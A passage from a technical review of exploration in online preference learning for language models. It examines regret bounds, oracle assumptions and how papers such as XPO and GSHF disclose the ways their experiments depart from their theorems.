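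Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor at all, and the lower bound partly answers this question. Their learner also starts with the reference policy and draws its second response from it, so it can get stuck in the same way in the two-response example. If ties go to the reference policy, its total regret is at least exp(1/(8β))/16, or about 17,000 at β = 0.01. Some exponential dependence on 1/β is then unavoidable, although the true exponent could be far below the 2/β in the proof.

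Kang's bound on total regret must contain a similar factor that is not stated. The density ratio in the analysis is exp(2B/β) for rewards of size at most B, and the margin lemmas show that certain gaps are positive but not how large they are. Kang describes the procedure as following Wu and colleagues, but it draws every response from the current policy, which can cause exponential delays even when the reference policy has good coverage.

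For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and A is better by 0.5. The learner considers only this possibility and the reverse, that B is better by 0.5. The first comparison between A and B favours B 38% of the time. When it does, the learner adopts the wrong reward, and at β = 0.1 its policy gives A only 0.7% of the time. The next pair containing both responses then takes about 75 rounds to appear, or about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.05. If the second response came from the reference policy, half of all pairs would still contain both, which would prevent the long delay. Total regret is finite whichever policy supplies the second response, as the theorem says. The language-model experiments collect a large first batch from the reference policy before any update, which also makes such an early mistake unlikely.

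### Which oracles remain

Greedy sampling needs no enhancer search, uncertainty estimates or non-convex bonus. This brings the theory closer to iterative DPO, which many developers already use. The proofs still assume that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood reward in every round, with no allowance for stopping early. With general preferences, they also assume that it computes an exact Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues approximated the equilibrium by repeated substitution, which converged in their six-action simulation.

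Greedy sampling makes the planning oracle more important, because it explores only through the randomness that an exact Gibbs policy retains. At β = 0.1, such a policy gives every response at least 1/22,000 of its reference probability, but a trained network guarantees no such minimum. The narrow policy from the planning section samples only from responses that make up 0.7% of the Gibbs policy's probability, so its samples can never reveal an error in the reward of any other response. An enhancer or a bonus might still steer the learner towards those other responses. A purely greedy learner can be corrected only by samples from the reference policy, but iterative DPO usually draws both responses from the current policy instead.

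The theorems also assume that the learner can see the same response more than once. In training, each prompt typically appears once, with two responses, so the model can learn about a response that is rare for one prompt only by generalising from similar behaviour on other prompts. The eluder dimension is meant to measure this generalisation, but nobody can compute it for a language model.

### Evidence from language models

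The experiments in earlier sections suggest that passive sampling is nearly enough for ordinary chat prompts, since neither XPO nor SE-POPO clearly beat iterative DPO on them. Both comparisons used β = 0.1. At that value, according to the argument by Xie and colleagues, passive sampling should fail for a long time only when reward gaps are several units.

The bonuses of Li and colleagues (2025) helped much more on maths, where training used problems that the starting model rarely solved, than on chat prompts. The analysis of rare responses predicts this pattern, since passive sampling should do worst where good answers seldom appear. The pattern is weaker evidence that exploration itself helps, because the bonuses may work partly by strengthening the DPO loss.

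A more direct test would train the same model with and without a bonus at several values of β, with repeated runs at each. If the theory is right, the two methods should perform about equally at large β, and the bonus should help increasingly as β falls. The experiment would also need to record how often the reference policy produces the responses that the better model ends up giving. Without this record, a gain at small β could come from the bonus stabilising training instead of leading the model to new responses.

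## What each paper says about the assumptions it drops

None of the language-model experiments described so far fully met the conditions of the theorem behind it. Readers can allow for this if the authors tell them. The table grades how openly the authors state each departure:

- *With the experiment*: the authors state it in their account of the experiment, including how they implemented the algorithm for it.
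- *Elsewhere*: they state it only in another part of the paper, such as the theory section.
- *Not mentioned*: they do not state it anywhere.

Reporting the number of rounds is enough for that column, because readers can compare it with the theorem. For the other columns, the authors must also say that they ran a substitute or a variant, because a setting such as "two epochs" does not tell a newcomer that the theorem assumed an exact minimum.

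| | Exact fitting | Planning | Exploration | Labels | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSHF | – | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | – | With the experiment |
| XPO (2024 preprint) | Elsewhere | No separate step | With the experiment | Not mentioned | With the experiment |
| VPO | With the experiment | No separate step | – | – | With the experiment |
| SELM | – | No separate step | – | – | With the experiment |
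| SE-POPO | – | No separate step | With the experiment | – | With the experiment |
| GEB | – | No separate step | With the experiment | – | No requirement |

A dash means that a cell has no grade, though the paper may still discuss the assumption. GEB's theorem does not bound regret or the amount of data, so it requires no particular number of rounds.

### Planning and exact fitting

When Xiong and colleagues define the planning oracle in GSHF, they say openly that they are leaving out the computational challenges for the time being. They call the setting an "ideal case", in which nobody has to worry about tuning the reinforcement learning method. A later section on implementation lists PPO, DPO and a related loss as ways to approximate the oracle. The abstract makes a stronger claim, describing a "robust approximation" of the oracle. The experiments don't establish this, because they don't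 measure how far the trained policy is from the Gibbs policy.

Exact fitting gets less attention. Xiong and colleagues define no oracle for it. They write that the learner can compute the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that developers also do this with language models in practice. The assumption is harmless for the theorem, because the log-likelihood is concave with linear rewards and a standard solver can get as close to the maximum as needed. It becomes demanding only when a neural network replaces the linear model, and they do not mention that difference when they refer to practice.

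Xie and colleagues discuss how hard it is to minimise the XPO loss. Because earlier optimistic algorithms were intractable, they ask why their own result is not "too good to be true". They answer that the loss is differentiable, but they admit that it is still non-convex and probably hardest to minimise at small β. This concession is significant because they also say that small β is the main focus of the paper. In a footnote, they leave the analysis of the optimisation landscape to future work.

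That discussion is in the theory section. The appendix on the experiment lists two epochs per round, a batch size of 16, and a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. With 20,000 comparisons, two epochs amount to 2,500 updates. Xie and colleagues present these settings as ordinary implementation details. They do not say that the updates stand in for the algorithm's exact minimiser. They also do not report the loss that training reached, so readers cannot estimate the optimisation error, which the proof multiplies by at least 10,000 at the experiment's bonus weights.

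The VPO paper comes closest to saying that a short training run replaces the exact minimiser. Cen and colleagues say they took a few gradient steps per round instead of solving the problem, but this was in their small bandit experiment. Neither GSHF, in its implementation section, nor XPO, in its appendix, says anything similar about a language model. A simple check would be to continue training on the same comparisons and report how much further the loss falls, which would at least give a lower bound on the optimisation error.

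### Exploration

Xiong and colleagues concede that they cannot compute the enhancer for a neural network. They say in the theory section that choosing one is challenging because uncertainty estimates for networks have no closed form, and in the implementation section they describe the available substitutes as heuristic.

Xiong and colleagues call the version with an enhancer "Online GSHF" to stress that it needs exploration, but their larger experiment on online learning used best-of-8 sampling, which selects for high estimated reward and not for uncertainty. Because of the name, someone who turns straight to the results may assume that the theorem covers the procedure used. "Hybrid GSHF" is a more accurate name, since the second response in the hybrid experiment came from the initial model, as the theorem allows.

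XPO's main departure was to sample both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues report this in the appendix as a setting of the general version of the algorithm, which is enough for XPO's grade in the table. But they do not repeat their warning that such sampling can prevent exploration at small β.

The general algorithm computes its bonus on a separate set of responses from the second policy. According to the same appendix, the experiment reused the comparison data instead, so the bonus applied to both preferred and rejected responses. Xie and colleagues report this only in symbols, as a setting, and do not discuss its effect.

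The SE-POPO paper handles a similar change better. It says which part of its bonus it drops and why, and it bounds the effect, so readers can judge the change. The GEB paper also explains why it computes its bonus only on rejected responses, although its explanation is less convincing.

### Labels

XPO's theorem allows an AI annotator if its labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Xie and colleagues name the pairwise preference model they used. They do not mention that its preferences may not fit any reward function, or say whether they drew its labels at random.

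Xiong and colleagues say clearly that a 13-billion-parameter reward model serves as the ground truth in their smaller experiment. Later in the same section, they describe the 52,000 labels for the hybrid method as a budget of "online human feedback", although the reward model supplied them. This loose wording could mislead someone who reads only the description of the budget.

They also report filtering out low-quality responses to get their 77,000 offline comparisons. In the theory of online learning, the learner keeps every comparison it collects. Filtering probably helps training, but the remaining pairs no longer have the distribution that sampling from the initial model would produce.

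### An equilibrium oracle for general preferences

Ye and colleagues avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback under General KL-Regularized Preference* (2024). Their target is a Nash equilibrium with a KL penalty, as in the general-preference results on greedy sampling. Their oracle returns the equilibrium for an estimated preference model, which is harder than computing a Gibbs policy. The equilibrium satisfies

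π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp(w(a, π) / β) / Z(x),

where w(a, π) is the probability that response a beats a response drawn from π. The formula resembles the one for the Gibbs policy, but the unknown policy appears on both sides.

A natural method is to insert a guess on the right side, compute the left side, and repeat with the result. This converged in a simulation by Wu and colleagues, but it can fail. For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, and each response always beats the next in a cycle. The equilibrium also gives them equal probability, but at β = 0.1 each repetition multiplies a small deviation from it by about 2.9. Deviations shrink only if β is above 0.29. An implementation would need a more careful method, and a neural network could only approximate the answer.

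Xie and colleagues also criticise the exploration step of Ye and colleagues in the related-work appendix of the conference version of their paper. They say that the step requires solving a rather complicated optimisation problem, that it is unclear whether anyone could implement it faithfully for language models, and that Ye and colleagues' experiments used a heuristic only loosely inspired by the theory. Xie and colleagues were assessing a competitor to their own method, XPO. The XPO experiment also differed from the algorithm in the paper's main theorem, though by less, since it kept the same form of loss.

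### The training recipe behind XPO's experiment

For their XPO experiment, Xie and colleagues used the starting model, prompts, preference model and iterative DPO pipeline from *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong and colleagues, but changed how the learner forms pairs and added the bonus to the loss.

Several of XPO's departures from theory therefore came from the recipe, including the three rounds, the large batches and the pairwise annotator. The decision to draw both responses from the current policy may also have come from it, although Xie and colleagues do not say so. Reusing an established recipe is reasonable and makes the comparison with DPO fairer. Xie and colleagues also recomputed all the baseline scores under the same configuration. But the experiment tests whether one extra term improves an existing recipe, so it is weaker evidence about the algorithm in the theorem, which chooses its pairs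 differently and updates after every comparison.

In the conference version, Xie and colleagues describe selecting the best and worst responses as a heuristic that may promote exploration but has no provable guarantee. They also say that Xiong, Dong and their colleagues had already found significant benefits from iterative DPO with passive exploration. This fits the XPO results, in which plain iterative DPO accounts for most of the improvement.

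### How the XPO paper changed between versions

The XPO paper appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2025. The algorithm and main theorem stayed the same, but the claims and evidence changed.

| | Preprint, 2024 | ICLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | First "practical and provably sample-efficient" method of its kind | First "simple, yet provably sample-efficient" method of its kind |
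| Language-model experiments | One section and an appendix | None |
| Fewer rounds with larger batches | Asserted | Asserted and proved |
| Failure of online DPO | For a specially chosen reference policy | Also for an arbitrary reference policy |

In the preprint, Xie and colleagues ask whether they can develop "practical, provable, and empirically efficient" exploration methods. In the conference version, they ask only for simple methods with a proof of sample efficiency. They also removed the mention of promising empirical performance from the abstract, where they describe the work as an initial step towards a theoretical understanding.

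The published paper does not explain why the preprint's experiments were removed. The preprint called them preliminary, warned that results differed widely between random seeds, and left a fuller evaluation to future work. The published paper therefore offers no empirical support for the method, but given those caveats, the removal is not evidence that the results were wrong.

Xie and colleagues changed a paragraph's heading from "Practicality" to "Simplicity" and now say there that the paper's focus is purely theoretical. But they still describe XPO as "highly practical" and as a drop-in replacement for online DPO. That claim is plausible in the limited sense that the code needs only a small change, but they leave open whether ordinary training finds the minimum that the theorem requires.

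#### The new theorem on large batches

Theorem D.1 in the conference version proves a guarantee for fewer rounds with larger batches. With T rounds of K comparisons each, the best policy falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

VC/T + (V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / (KT)).

As before, V limits the density ratios, R is the reward range and C is the coverability coefficient. A larger batch reduces the second term but not the first. To get within ε of the optimum, the learner therefore needs on the order of VC/ε policy updates, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a number proportional to 1/ε² in the original theorem. Ignoring the other factors, this can reduce the number of updates by a factor of about 100 at ε = 0.01.

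The theorem confirms the limit on batching that the preprint's proof implied, and it does not justify using only three rounds, as the experiment did. The constants in the new proof can make the first term as large as 18VC/T. With V = 1 and C = 2, that is 12 after three rounds, while rewards span only about one unit. The term falls to 0.1 after 360 rounds. The theorem also assumes that the second response comes from a fixed policy, but in the experiment that policy changed from round to round.

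#### The stronger lower bound

The preprint's example of passive exploration failing used a reference policy designed to make the better response unlikely. Proposition E.1 in the conference version allows any reference policy over K responses. At least one response must have probability at most 1/K, and the proof gives that response a reward of 1 and all the others a reward of 0. With constant probability, online DPO then stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for K/2 rounds. The learner considers only two policies in this example, so coverability is small and XPO's theorem gives a useful guarantee.

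K can be at most exp(1/(8β)), which is about 520 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01. The failure can therefore last about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The proposition requires β to be below about 0.09, so it does not cover the experiments, which use a slightly larger value of 0.1.

The new result shows that the bad case can arise without a contrived reference policy. But the proof still relies on a contrived reward, which is chosen after the reference policy is fixed and always favours the rarest response. Fine-tuned language models may often give good answers a reasonable probability, and the proposition does not establish how common the bad case is.

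The conference version also corrects a constant in the proof. The preprint claimed that the failure occurs with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, but the calculation supports a lower bound of only 25%, which Xie and colleagues now give. The correction does not affect the conclusion that the delay can be exponential in 1/β.

### Claims of priority and performance

Xie and colleagues claim to be first among methods with general function approximation, meaning that the theory is not limited to a special form such as linear rewards. Their claim can stand despite GSHF, whose theorem assumes linear rewards, but the contrast between the two methods is smaller than they suggest. In both versions of their paper, they group GSHF with methods that explore passively and need a reference policy with good coverage. Only one variant of GSHF fits that description. For the variant with an enhancer,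 Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee without such coverage, and they emphasise this advantage. Xie and colleagues cite the GSHF paper under an earlier title, so they may be describing an earlier version.

In the preprint, Xie and colleagues also say that XPO performs about as well as an industry-level model, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
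|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 32.58 | 20.7 | 75.59 |

"Comparable" is fair, since each model leads on one chat benchmark and they are nearly equal on maths. But the comparison doesn't show how much exploration contributed, because the two models were trained in entirely different ways. Plain iterative DPO scored only slightly lower than XPO on the two chat benchmarks, so it would support a similar claim.

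In the abstract of the SE-POPO paper, Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a "systematic evaluation confirms" their algorithm is more sample-efficient than methods with and without exploration. Its narrow lead over XPO, measured without repeated runs, is consistent with better sample efficiency but does not confirm it.

Xiong and colleagues also claim too much when they present their experiments as a way to verify their theoretical findings. The smaller experiment supports one finding, that labels on fresh responses help. But neither experiment includes the uncertainty-seeking enhancer, so they cannot verify the theorem that depends on it.

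### Which omissions are misleading

These papers do not drop all of their assumptions silently. An exact minimiser is a normal part of a theorem about sample complexity, which isolates how much data a learner needs, and specialists do not read the minimisation step as a claim that a computer can carry it out. Unspecified constants and finite policy classes are also normal in such theorems. Xie and colleagues say explicitly that they use finite classes to simplify the presentation, following standard practice in reinforcement learning theory. The conference version of their paper reports no experiment, so there is no substitute to disclose.

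This convention is a weaker defence when authors train a language model and present the result as support for the theory, because readers then need to know which parts of the theorem the experiment preserved. The most misleading omission concerns XPO's second response. In the preprint, Xie and colleagues reported the sampling policy but did not connect it with their own warning against it, which they could have done in one sentence in the experiment section.

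The preprint's remark about large batches could also mislead readers into thinking that the theorem covers three iterations. Xie and colleagues wrote that the guarantee continues to hold with fewer iterations, "as in Iterative DPO", and then described an experiment with three. The later theorem lets us calculate how many iterations are necessary, and three are far too few even with favourable values of V and C.

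The disclosure problem is less serious for exact fitting. Xie and colleagues state the non-convexity and report the number of epochs, and most machine-learning researchers know that two epochs do not guarantee a minimum. However, they may not know how sensitive XPO's guarantee is to a small optimisation error, because the theorem has no term for it. The problem is worse for the labels, because a reader cannot tell from XPO's experiment section whether the labels were random or always favoured the response that the preference model ranked higher. Repeating the experiment with the other choice could change how far training moves the policy.
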